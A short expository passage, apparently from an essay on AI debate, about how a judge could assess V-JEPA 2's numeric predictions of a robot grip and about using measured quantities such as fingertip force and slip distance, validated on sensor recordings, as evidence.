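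A judge also can't look at V-JEPA 2's predictions, because they are lists of numbers rather than pictures. Trainers would need another network to turn them into video. If the numbers didn't show whether the glass was slipping, that network would have to fill in the missing detail, and it might draw the firm grip that appears in most of its training videos. A system that predicts video directly avoids this conversion, but it can also invent details, and it needs more computation.

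Measurements might be better evidence than video. Each agent could predict the force on a fingertip, the distance the glass will slip or the time until it reaches the shelf, and experimenters could train readouts for these quantities on sensor recordings, without human judgments. The judge would then only need to know how much slipping is too much. Before a debate, experimenters could check the predictions against a few hundred recorded grips, including failed ones, and let the agents predict only as far ahead as the readouts remain accurate.
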